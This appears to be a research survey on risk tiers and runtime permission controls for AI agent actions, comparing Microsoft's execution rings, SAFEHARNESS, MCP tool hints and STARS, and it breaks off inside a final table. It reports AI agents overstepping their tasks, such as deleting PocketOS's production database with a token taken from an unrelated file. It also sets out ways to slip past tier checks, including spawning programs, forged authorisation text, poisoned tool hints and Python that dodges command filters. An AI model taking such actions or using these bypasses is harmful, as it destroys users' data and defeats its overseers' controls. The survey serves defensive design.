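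Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, collected operating figures on railway signalling equipment designed for SIL 4. Four types of interlocking, which prevent signals from sending trains into conflict, and the European control units on board trains had together run for about 710 million hours without a failure causing an accident. To be cautious, Short assumed one accident, which gave a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

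But SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, most of which do not cause accidents. Short had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures, but the industry publishes almost no data on them, so he drew a comparison with trains passing red signals in Britain, where about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases had led to an accident. Assuming between 100 and 1,000 failures per accident, he arrived at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

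The figure is an upper bound, so it does not show that the equipment performs at SIL 2. It assumes an accident that never happened and leaves out most of the equipment in service. Short estimated that fuller data might lower it to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band, but he called this a conjecture. The record is reassuring about signalling, but it does not settle whether the equipment meets the number in the standard.

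Aviation has a longer record. According to Daniels and Tudor, more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and after nearly 30 years no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements. This is good evidence that the whole practice works, including the testing, backup systems and pilots, but it cannot show how much the differences between levels contributed.

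Daniels and Tudor trace the accidents that did involve software to the requirements. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight. This rule was meant to stop them from deploying in flight, but the delay contributed to the aircraft running off the runway. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. More rigorous coding would not have prevented any of these accidents, because the software did what its designers had specified, in circumstances they had not foreseen.

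### Leaving part of the judgement until run time

Some safety engineers want machines to assess circumstances as they arise. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing standards suit closed systems with little automation. A machine that cannot assess the danger it faces must always act on worst-case assumptions, which makes it slow or restricts what it can do. The paper proposes that the machine continuously estimate the risk around it and its own current ability to stay safe, then choose the most useful behavior that is still safe.

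Time to collision is a common measure of risk on the road. A car 30 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Schneider and colleagues consider such measures insufficient because they take no account of how drivers react to one another. A better estimate needs a model of the other drivers, and often relies on machine learning to interpret camera images. The run-time judgement can then be no more accurate than the machine's perception, which is hard to assure.

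Conditional safety certificates leave less to the machine. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces the idea to John Rushby, who proposed completing part of a system's certification while it runs, and to Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, who introduced the certificates. The certificates are meant for equipment from different manufacturers that may first be connected in use. According to *WAP* (2021), experts or an authorized body check each certificate in advance, as they would an ordinary one, but a conditional certificate contains several variants, each with conditions that the machine tests at run time.

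For example, a baler could control the speed of the tractor towing it. One variant of the tractor's certificate might permit this if the baler guarantees its commands at a stated integrity level and a sensor confirms that nobody is standing between the machines. Another variant might permit it without the sensor, but only at walking pace. When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor reads the baler's certificate and tests the conditions, each of which is either true or false. If no variant applies, the farmer keeps control of the speed. The tractor selects only from safety arguments that people have already approved, so a mistaken reading can lead it to the wrong variant but not to one that nobody has examined.

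Engineers normally calculate once, at the design stage, how much risk remains after all the safeguards. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a method that recalculates this risk for each hazard as conditions change. When the estimate passes a preset threshold, the machine goes to a safe state. In the paper's two examples, a self-driving car stops and an underwater vehicle rises to the surface. Access-control researchers have proposed a similar calculation for requests to use data.

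Both methods need a safe state to fall back on. A tractor can return control to the farmer and a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch itself off. Both methods have also been demonstrated mainly on example systems and have no service record comparable to those of signalling and aviation, so it is too early to say whether they prevent more accidents than fixed levels do.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

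The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a listing of standards in preparation, shows that voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition keeps the SILs but distinguishes more clearly between the level a function requires and the capability a component has achieved. Redmill had complained that the two were confused. The new edition also adds detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check the work.

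For software, Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements to repeat tests after a change and a separate annex on data-driven systems. In the 2010 edition, "data-driven systems" meant programs that engineers adapt with configuration data, such as the track layout of a railway station, not machine learning. That edition mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use at SIL 2 and above.

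ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) proposes a way to fill the gap by sorting AI components along two scales. One is whether existing safety methods can assure the technology fully, partly with additional methods, or not at all. The other is what the component does, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. A learned model that only helps engineers during design therefore needs less assurance than the same model controlling the brakes. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The car industry has its own document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers topics such as choosing training data and arguing that a learned component is safe enough.

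Until engineers can assure a learned component directly, they usually avoid relying on it alone. Schneider and colleagues describe designs in which other channels supervise it. A neural network might steer a vehicle while a much simpler program, which engineers can check by established methods, stops the vehicle if anything comes too close. The high integrity level then applies to the simple program.

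Integrity levels also leave out harm caused by systems that work as designed, which is common with AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driver-assistance camera can misclassify a white trailer as sky even when no part has failed. Car makers handle such cases under another standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which has no integrity levels. They search for conditions that would trigger a dangerous response, change the design or restrict where drivers may use the system, and test again. The deletion at PocketOS resembles this kind of hazard more than a malfunction, because the command that erased the database worked correctly.

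## How fixed risk tiers for agent actions are assigned and enforced

A developer who assigns risk tiers to an agent's tools can seldom study the setting where the tools will be used, as a safety engineer can, because the same tool may go to thousands of users with different data. Developers therefore tend to base the tier on properties the action has wherever it runs, such as whether it changes anything and whether anyone can undo the change.

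Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (2026), a set of open-source packages that check agents' actions as they run, assigns and enforces risk tiers in detail. It borrows its vocabulary from operating systems. Microsoft's launch announcement said that operating systems had solved a similar problem decades ago with kernels, privilege rings and process isolation. Kernels and process isolation did solve much of it, but most operating systems left the middle rings unused, and the toolkit relies on middle rings.

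### How an action gets its ring

A developer who registers an action with the toolkit fills in a descriptor. It names the action, the call that performs it, any call that undoes it, and how long the undo stays available. Only three of the declared properties determine the ring: whether the action is administrative, whether it is fully, partly or not at all reversible, and whether it only reads data. The draft specification from Microsoft applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

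1. An administrative action requires Ring 0 (Root).
2. An action that changes something irreversibly requires Ring 1 (Privileged).
3. A read-only action requires Ring 3 (Sandbox).
4. Any other action requires Ring 2 (Standard).

As in Multics, a lower number means more privilege. Ring 2 covers both fully and partly reversible actions, however long the undo window lasts. The specification also gives each action a risk weight, by default 0.2 for fully reversible actions, 0.65 for partly reversible ones and 0.95 for irreversible ones, but the rule for assigning rings does not use it.

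The ring an action is assigned depends heavily on how the developer fills in the descriptor. Microsoft's tutorial *Execution Sandboxing* treats a deployment to Kubernetes, a system for running software on a cluster of computers, as irreversible and puts it in Ring 1. A sample workflow later in the tutorial deploys to a staging environment and includes a call to roll the deployment back. A developer who counted that rollback as an undo would mark the action reversible, and the rule would put it in Ring 2. Either choice is defensible, since a rollback restores the old program but not any data the new one has damaged.

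### How an agent gets its ring

The toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1, which combines its reputation with factors in its environment. An agent whose score is above 0.95 enters Ring 1 if the system has also recorded "consensus", a term the specification does not define. A score above 0.60 puts an agent in Ring 2, and anything lower puts it in Ring 3, where unknown agents start. Even the highest score does not give an agent access to Ring 0, where a human engineer has to vouch for the operation through a separate channel.

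When the agent requests an action, the toolkit refuses anything that requires Ring 0. Otherwise it compares the two numbers and refuses if the agent's ring number is higher than the action's. In the tutorial's example the agent has a score of 0.72, which puts it in Ring 2:

- Reading a file requires Ring 3. Since 2 is not greater than 3, the agent may read it.
- Deploying to the cluster requires Ring 1. Since 2 is greater than 1, the agent may not deploy.

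The agent's ring can change. If its score drops to 0.55, it falls to Ring 3 and loses the reversible changes that Ring 2 allows. If its score rises to 0.97 and the system records consensus, it enters Ring 1 and may deploy. The deployment keeps its Ring 1 label whether the cluster runs a demonstration or a payment service, and whether or not the new release has passed its tests. An administrator can override an action's ring, but the new ring also applies to every later call.

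An agent can also request a temporary promotion, which the specification calls elevation. It must give the target ring, the duration and a reason. Elevation to Ring 1 requires a score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from a sponsor, while Ring 2 requires a score of at least 0.50. Elevation lasts five minutes by default and at most an hour. The agent in the example has a score of 0.72, which is too low for Ring 1 even with a sponsor.

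Elevation adds some context to the decision, because the sponsor can look at the particular release before vouching for it. But the promotion covers every action the ring allows. The tutorial's sample request is to deploy an approved release, and for the next five minutes the ring check would let the agent make any other irreversible change, including a deletion. This is only a design in the public preview, which denies every elevation request.

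A parent agent cannot create a child agent in a more privileged ring than its own. This blocks one way of gaining privilege, but it does not stop an agent from persuading an unrelated, more trusted agent to act for it.

### Tensions in the specification

The specification contains three trust thresholds for Ring 1. Permanent assignment requires 0.95 and elevation requires 0.85. These two are compatible, since a short elevation with a sponsor can reasonably require less trust than permanent assignment. The third, 0.70, is listed as the default threshold for the component that enforces the rings, but the enforcement procedure compares only ring numbers and never uses a score. If a programmer applied the 0.70 threshold directly, the agent in the example would qualify for Ring 1 and could deploy.

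Ring 3 is for read-only actions, but its default settings give an agent no network or file access. A Ring 3 agent that asks to read a file therefore passes the ring comparison but fails the resource check. Elsewhere, the specification contradicts this default by always allowing an agent to use its own session directory. The tutorial's sample Ring 3 tools are web search and file reading, both of which the default settings would block. The specification also sets the Ring 3 rate limit at five requests per second, but the tutorial sets it at ten per minute.

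Microsoft could fix these inconsistencies in a revision, and they are weak evidence about fixed tiers in general. The boundary between Rings 1 and 2 is a harder problem. By default a Ring 2 agent may start other programs, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the software, notes that the toolkit enforces its rules in Python code, not in the operating system's kernel. An agent barred from calling the deployment action might still start a program that deploys to the cluster. If that program can find valid credentials and reach the cluster over the network, Rings 1 and 2 have equivalent privilege, as rings 0 and 1 do on an x86 processor that relies on paging alone.

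The project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers so that the operating system keeps them apart. The tutorial's sample settings also deny Ring 2 agents the tool for executing code. That would close this particular route, but the block relies on the tool's name rather than the ring number.

### Why Microsoft chose rings

Microsoft's design record *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026) explains why the toolkit does not rely on role-based access control (RBAC), which gives permissions to job roles such as "auditor" or "database administrator", to limit what agents can do. The toolkit's developers kept RBAC for human administrators. They thought static roles alone could not represent the risk of an action, whether someone could reverse it, or an agent's loss of trust over time. They wanted a small, predictable set of levels that corresponded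 to how much damage an agent could do. Four rings also gave unknown agents a safe starting point, and developers did not have to invent a role for every kind of agent.

Rings also make violations easy to grade. In the tutorial, attempting an action one ring above the agent's own triggers a warning, two rings above counts as high severity, and three as critical.

According to the record, rings are "coarser than full role modeling", and other controls on top of them handle detailed authorization. For example, the tutorial's sample settings add a list of tools to each ring, so that a Ring 2 agent may write files and call outside services but may not delete files, and a Ring 1 agent may do anything except drop a database.

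The deletion of the PocketOS database shows how much depends on those lists. If the company had registered that deletion as a separate, irreversible action, the ring check would have blocked an agent with a score of 0.72 from performing it. But the tutorial also assigns Ring 2 to a general tool for calling outside services, and the check would have allowed the same agent to send the deletion through that tool.

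The toolkit has changed quickly. The guide describes version 3.7.0 as a public preview, and *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, refers to a version 4 that consolidated the packages. The review advises companies to wait until the package boundaries are stable before relying on the toolkit in production. Microsoft's documentation lists both the execution specification and the four-ring decision, so the basic design appears to stand, but the thresholds may differ between releases.

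### Tiers with a movable ceiling

In Microsoft's design, an agent's standing changes with its trust score. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lowers an agent's privileges when it detects an attack. It puts each tool in one of five tiers, in ascending order: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, it issues a signed token for each tool the agent may use. A token expires after 600 seconds or 50 uses, so an attacker who takes over a session cannot use its tools indefinitely.

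Each call's tier must also be at or below a ceiling. The ceiling is normally the destructive tier, so all tools are available. When a separate check confirms an attack, the system restores an earlier saved state and lowers the ceiling by one tier, which removes the destructive tools. Another attack removes the network tools as well, and after four reductions the agent can only read. Five consecutive safe actions raise the ceiling by one tier. The tools keep their tier labels throughout, as in Microsoft's toolkit.

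The tier order has a weakness that the nested rings of Multics did not have, because a tool in a lower tier can do things that belong to a higher one. A shell tool would naturally belong in the execute tier, below network and destructive tools, but shell commands can send data over a network and delete files. In one of the paper's examples, an unprotected agent used a single shell tool to upload a directory's contents to an attacker and then delete the directory. Lowering the ceiling by two tiers would have left that tool available. In the protected run, the first attempts to upload and delete failed because a rule recognized dangerous text in the arguments passed to the tool.

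### Hiding a tool until someone has authorized its use

Most of these systems let the model request a dangerous action and then refuse the request. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead keep a tool off the model's list until the agent needs it and is authorized to use it. Each tool has a low, medium or high risk level. Low covers reading and similar actions, medium covers limited or reversible changes, and high covers actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. Two people labeled the tools using a written rubric, and when they disagreed, the tool got the higher level.

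Each medium-risk or high-risk tool also has a list of facts that the system must establish before the tool appears. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent finds and reads the email and drafts a reply, but the tool for sending email appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would not need that tool and would never see it, so it could not follow an instruction planted in the email to send the message elsewhere.

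The risk level also affects which route the system chooses. It adds up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-, medium- and high-risk tools have risk values of 0, 1 and 4, and a higher λ makes the system more cautious by giving risk more weight. The route with the lowest score is chosen. With λ = 2, a shortcut through one high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so it loses to a route through four low-risk tools, which scores 4 + 2 × 0 = 4. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 3 and is chosen, but the system then blocks it for lack of authorization. In Iyer and Babu's tests, this lower setting made the agent fail half the tasks that needed an authorized high-risk action.

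The protection depends on what can establish the facts. Iyer and Babu accept facts only from user confirmations, verification tools or system checks, never from the text of an email or web page. Even so, a fact can rest on weak evidence, as in their benchmark, which lists reading an email as the step that establishes approval to delete it.

### Hints from the author of a tool

Anyone can publish tools through the Model Context Protocol, so the person running an agent may not know the person who labeled its tools. Since March 2025, the protocol has let the author of a tool server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether it deals with outside parties. If the author omits the hints, each one defaults to the riskier answer.

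According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the client, the program that connects the agent to the server, decides how to use the hints. It might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. However, a malicious server can declare a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call the labels hints and require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

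The safeguard is weaker in practice than the rule suggests. Many servers supply no hints, clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install. Where users need a guarantee, the project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. It has also begun to discuss whether the client should evaluate some hints at run time.

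### Labels for a whole call

All these labels belong to a tool or a named action. *Do I Need the Cloud?* labels the complete call, including its arguments:

- R0 covers reading, such as searching a calendar.
- R1 covers minor changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafting an email without sending it.
- R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, such as sending the email.
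- R3 covers destruction and other changes that are hard to reverse, such as deleting many emails at once.

The system uses a small language model on the user's own computer and estimates how likely each proposed action is to be wrong. For R2 and R3 calls, it requires more confidence before letting the small model proceed. If confidence is too low, it checks again or hands the step to a stronger model elsewhere. The tier therefore affects how much confidence is required, but does not decide whether an action is permitted. The tier rules were set before the test and did not change during it, so the tiers are still fixed, but with a finer label.

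The table sets the schemes side by side.

| Scheme | What has the label | Who supplies it | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rings | A registered action; the agent has a ring too | Developer who declares the action's properties | Refusal if the agent has too little privilege |
| Five tiers with tokens | A tool | Developer who registers the tool | Refusal above a ceiling that drops after an attack |
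| Three risk levels | A tool | Annotators with a written rubric | Concealment of the tool until the agent has authorization |
| Protocol hints | A tool | Author of the tool server | The client's choice, often a confirmation prompt |
| R0 to R3 | A call with its arguments | Researcher's written rules | More checking or a stronger model |

### The case for fixed tiers

Fixed tiers are predictable because a developer can work out from the descriptors, before running anything, which registered actions an agent in Ring 2 may take. If a second language model judged each request instead, the developer could only test many requests and estimate how the model would treat the rest.

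Fixed tiers are easier to audit. Iyer and Babu argue that a reviewer can examine a limited set of tool descriptions instead of the unlimited range of actions a model might take. The reviewer can check which steps may establish each authorization without running the agent. This makes a wrong label easier to find, but the reviewer still has to know enough about how the tool is used to recognize the mistake.

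Lin and colleagues check the tier first because comparing two small numbers takes almost no time, whereas consulting a language model adds delay and expense to every action. The system therefore never consults a model about a call that the tier check would refuse anyway. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also checks each call against explicit rules first, because repeated reviews by a language model are slow, and consults a model only when the rules lack a permission that the agent needs.

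The main advantage of fixed tiers against prompt injection is that text in the conversation can't change them. One attack that Lin and colleagues tested inserts a false conversation in which the user appears to authorize any deletion without further confirmation. A language model that reads this conversation may treat the authorization as real, but it has no effect on a program that only compares tiers. The attacker has to find another route, such as a mislabeled tool or a permitted tool that can do the same damage.

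The same rigidity is a disadvantage when a user has a good reason for an action. If an agent tries to delete a folder that contains only its own temporary files, it cannot use that fact to change the result of the tier check.

### Experiments on what the tiers contribute

Few experiments isolate the effect of risk tiers. Lin and colleagues report large gains for their whole system. In one setup, the share of tasks with unsafe behavior fell from 51 to 29 percent, while task completion fell only from 95 to 94 percent. But the system also filters incoming text, consults judge models and restores saved states, so the headline comparison does not show how much the tiers contributed. The tools were also simulated.

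Iyer and Babu compared their system with a simpler one that also shows the agent only the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk. In tests with seven commercial and open models, planted instructions led to a high-risk call in 25 percent of trials under the simpler system and in none under theirs. Both systems completed every task that required an authorized high-risk action.

The 25 percent reflects the test's design, in which Iyer and Babu gave 20 of the 80 tasks a dangerous shortcut. No injected call succeeded at λ = 0.5 or λ = 2, so the risk penalty affected how many tasks the agent finished but not its safety. The protection came from withholding tools until the authorization facts were present, and the risk label determined which tools needed those facts. When the attacker could forge the facts, the rate returned to 25 percent.

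*Do I Need the Cloud?* reports a test of its system with and without risk information. In both cases, the system completed 82.7 percent of 52 tasks and sent the same share of steps to the stronger model. It carried out two wrong actions rated R2 or higher with the risk information and three without it. The tasks contained no R3 actions, so the test could not show whether the tier for destructive calls helps.

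*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which reports the least favorable result, grades actions only by how well someone could reverse them. A person assigns the grades for each tool in advance. The top grade is for actions that can be undone exactly. The second is for actions that can be undone exactly only while some condition holds, which the system checks against the current state. The third is for actions that someone can make up for at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The last two, which score 0, are for actions that use something up permanently or have effects outside the system. The system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and vetoes the action if the score is below 0.80.

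Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models. It raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the weaker models, in one case from 0.35 to 0.46, but lowered the strongest model's score from 0.66 to 0.54. Scores on retail tasks mostly fell, probably because the customers wanted changes that the system vetoed.

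Kang and colleagues caution that these scores do not directly measure harm prevented or separate the effect of checking whether an action can be undone from the effect of blocking more actions. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes can score better just by making fewer changes, so the gains on airline tasks do not show that dangerous changes were graded correctly.

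## How the danger of one action changes with its context

A system that vetoes more actions will usually stop more dangerous ones, so risk tiers should be judged by how well they distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. An action's name gives some guidance, since deleting is generally riskier than reading. But the same action can be safe in one case and disastrous in another, depending on its arguments, the state of its target, the task it serves and where the instruction came from.

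One missing character can make a routine file deletion destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). In a command shell, the program that runs typed commands, a bare tilde stands for the user's home directory. The agent did not mark the tilde as an ordinary character, so the command deleted the home directory.

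The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of its target. "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to the last version recorded in Git, which loses nothing if the developer has recorded everything but destroys a day's work if they haven't recorded it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's automated checker now receives the project's Git status before it judges such a command.

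Whether anyone wanted an action depends on the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a Git project, where a branch is a separate line of work. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user had asked the agent to remove those branches from the server, the same command would have been correct.

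Provenance matters when some detail of an agent's action comes from a source other than the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the company's accountant. An address from the user's own contacts is probably safe, but the same address is suspect if its only source is a stranger's email saying that the accountant has moved. Provenance can also reveal honest mistakes. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's.

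Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 76 of them the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive, and in 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. Only 21 involved prompt injection. The categories overlap, and victims of a well-hidden attack may never notice it, so the count probably understates the importance of provenance. Even so, actions that don't fit the task seem to be a more common problem than planted instructions.

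### The errors a name-only rule cannot avoid

Suppose a share p of an action's uses is dangerous. A rule based only on the action's name has to treat every use alike. If it allows them all, it is wrong in a share p of cases, and if it stops them all, it is wrong in a share 1 − p. Its error rate is therefore at least:

min(p, 1 − p)

Making the rule random cannot bring its error rate below the smaller of the two rates above. If the rule stops a randomly chosen share q of the uses, its error rate is (1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p), which is a weighted average of those two rates.

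The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If a missed danger costs M and a needless stop costs N, the lowest average cost per use that a name-only rule can achieve is:

min(p × M, (1 − p) × N)

If 20 of 1,000 deletions are dangerous, p is 0.02. Allowing them all produces 20 errors, while stopping them all produces 980, so the rule should allow every deletion if only the number of errors matters. But if a needless stop wastes one minute and a dangerous deletion takes 100 minutes to repair, allowing everything wastes 2,000 minutes and stopping everything wastes 980. The rule should then stop every deletion.

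A rule that also uses the path can do better than both. Suppose 900 of the deletions are in scratch folders and 2 of those are dangerous, while 18 of the other 100 are dangerous. The third rule in the table stops only the deletions outside scratch folders.

| Rule | Dangerous deletions that run | Needless stops | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Stop all | 0 | 980 | 980 |
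| Stop outside scratch folders | 2 | 82 | 282 |

The third rule makes 84 errors, more than the first rule's 20, but most of them waste little time. Its advantage depends on how much time each missed danger wastes. Above 449 minutes, stopping everything wastes less time overall, because the third rule misses two dangerous deletions in scratch folders. Below about 5 minutes, allowing everything wastes less. Context is therefore most useful between these extremes, and a company whose data is irreplaceable may reasonably refuse all deletions by agents.

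In practice, the harm also varies from one mistake to the next. Among the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 31 percent were easy to recover from, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent involved data or secrets that the user could not get back. Their collection cannot be used to estimate p, because people seldom report deletions that went well.

Because p and the costs differ between users, allowing, asking and refusing could each be the best fixed answer for some of them. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents. When an agent used a built-in tool to write to a file outside the project, Cursor allowed it, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refused.

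A developer can reduce the unavoidable error by replacing a broad tool with narrower ones. If one tool deletes only scratch files and another deletes only production databases, p is close to 0 for the first and much higher for the second. This moves part of the context into the tool's name, much as tiers based on arguments do. Narrower tools work for distinctions the developer can anticipate, but coding agents do much of their work through a general shell tool that can run almost any program.

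Some products try to restrict the shell tool by matching the text of each command against a list of rules. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of such filters failing because they checked a command's text rather than its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command may not block a short Python program that deletes the same file. Users also weaken the filters. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice means almost any action.

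### Testing whether context improves a risk score

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how much a system gains by assessing each call as well as each tool. It studied skills, installable packages that give an agent new abilities. A skill's capability risk is what it could do in general. Its activation risk, or invocation risk, is the danger of one proposed use, given the user's request and what has happened so far. A skill that runs shell commands always has a high capability risk. Its activation risk is low if the agent is using it to list local files, but high if a web page has just instructed the agent to find passwords and send them elsewhere.

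People can label the capabilities of tools quite consistently. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label what each of 120 tools could do, based on its name, description and input format. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But each label described the tool's strongest capability, so it was the same whether a particular use was safe or dangerous.

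STARS calculates the two risks separately. The capability score comes from the skill's permissions, its description and how far its publisher can be trusted. The activation score combines five signals:

- risky or destructive intent in the user's request
- sensitive arguments
- the trustworthiness of earlier tool outputs
- risk that has built up over earlier steps
- data from untrusted sources flowing into a dangerous operation

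These cover the task, the arguments and provenance, but not the current state of the target, such as whether a database has a backup.

The system rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. With the default settings, this is:

combined risk = 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × activation

The system allows a call with a total score below 0.10, blocks one that scores 0.70 or more, and sends anything in between for confirmation or further review. A skill with a capability score of 0.8 and an activation score of 0.2 has a total of 0.53, so its call goes to review. If the activation score rises to 0.9, the total is 0.845 and the system blocks the call. Even with an activation score of 0, the total would be 0.44, so this skill could never run without review.

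To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built SIA-Bench, a set of 3,000 proposed calls. Each record contains the user's request, a description of the skill, the runtime context and a label of allow, escalate or block. They used 1,600 records for training, 500 for tuning and 450 for testing on familiar kinds of cases. The other 450 contained only prompt injection attacks, which did not appear in the training or tuning records.

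The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a method ranks dangerous calls above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of calls that are dangerous, which is the baseline in the "no audit" row.

| Method | Familiar cases | Held-out injection |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.169 | 0.364 |
| STARS capability score alone | 0.188 | 0.339 |
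| Agent Audit, a static scanner | 0.169 | 0.380 |
| Request and arguments | 0.189 | 0.399 |
| Request, arguments and runtime context | 0.195 | 0.405 |
| Capability and context combined | 0.204 | 0.439 |

On the injection attacks, the best static method scored 0.380, the method with full context 0.405 and the combination 0.439. If a reviewer could check only the 45 highest-ranked calls, about 19 would be dangerous under the static scanner's ranking, 24 under the context method's and 25 under the combined method's. A random selection of 45 would contain about 16. STARS's own capability score did worse than random, with only about 4 dangerous calls in its top 45.

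On familiar cases, the gains were small, from 0.188 for the best static method to 0.195 with context and 0.204 for the combination. A reviewer checking 45 calls would have found about 9 dangerous ones with either the capability score or the combined method. The combined method ranked the calls slightly better overall, but its scores were less accurate estimates of risk than the capability score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scoring each call should supplement static screening, not replace it.

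Turning the scores into decisions proved difficult. In tests on the injection attacks, one choice of weights and thresholds blocked no harmless calls but caught only 16 percent of the malicious ones. Another caught 52 percent but blocked 34 percent of harmless calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 89 to 51 percent. Better information reduced the unavoidable error, but it remained large.

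The researchers had no independent human ratings of risk on a continuous scale, so they built each risk target from two parts. The three labels, converted to 0, 0.5 and 1, made up 65 percent of the target, and a formula based on the type of attack, the context and the skill's permissions made up the other 35 percent. This risks circularity, because the formula uses some of the same evidence as the methods. But the main ranking results for the two context-based methods did not change when the researchers used the labels alone, so the formula cannot explain those results.

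The artificial test cases are a bigger limitation. Zhang and colleagues generated them by expanding a pool of example calls with templates and a language model. Dangerous calls made up 36 percent of the injection set, a far larger share than most users would encounter. The results support the claim that activation risk differs from capability risk, but they do not show how much context would help in ordinary use.

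### Agents that had the facts and went ahead

An agent may still take a harmful action after receiving the context that makes it harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screens. In each task, a fact on one screen made it harmful to confirm an action on another. In three versions, the agent had to pass through the page with that fact. The server delivered the page before the decision in every run with a DeepSeek model, yet the agent confirmed the harmful action in 39 to 87 percent of the runs.

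Results were worse when the fact was in an email that the agent did not need to open. Agents opened it in at most 6 percent of runs, and more than 92 percent of runs ended in harm. The agent stopped in 8 of the 9 runs where it opened the email. An agent can therefore fail by never looking for the relevant fact or by finding it and not acting on it.

Earlier models had a similar weakness. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 risky situations. The models recognized the danger more than 98 percent of the time when they read a general description of the situation, and 60 to 88 percent of the time when they read the full record of an agent's actions. When they had to act in the same situations themselves, they behaved safely less than 26 percent of the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the newer results in *SEAM* suggest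 that the gap between recognizing a danger and avoiding it has not closed.

### Production data that agents deleted

The PocketOS deletion involved all four kinds of context. The agent's task was in staging, but it named the live storage volume in its command. Crane, the company's founder, adds in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that nobody had asked for a deletion, and that the agent took the access token from an unrelated file, where the company kept it for managing domain names.

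Whether the deletion could be undone depended on how the request reached Railway, the cloud provider. According to the company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a user who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. When a program requested the same deletion through Railway's API, as the agent did, it took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

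Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, as Live Science also reports. The deletion had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable, and the company kept separate disaster backups elsewhere.

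The table shows how each scheme would have handled this deletion, as inferred from its published rules. The agent sent the deletion as a shell command, so the last column is closer to what happened.

| Scheme | If the deletion were a separate tool | If the agent used a general shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's execution rings | Refusal for an agent below Ring 1 | Probably allowed in Ring 2, unless a separate rule blocked the shell |
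| Five tiers with tokens | Allowed, because the ceiling drops only after a confirmed attack | Allowed, unless a separate rule recognized the command's text |
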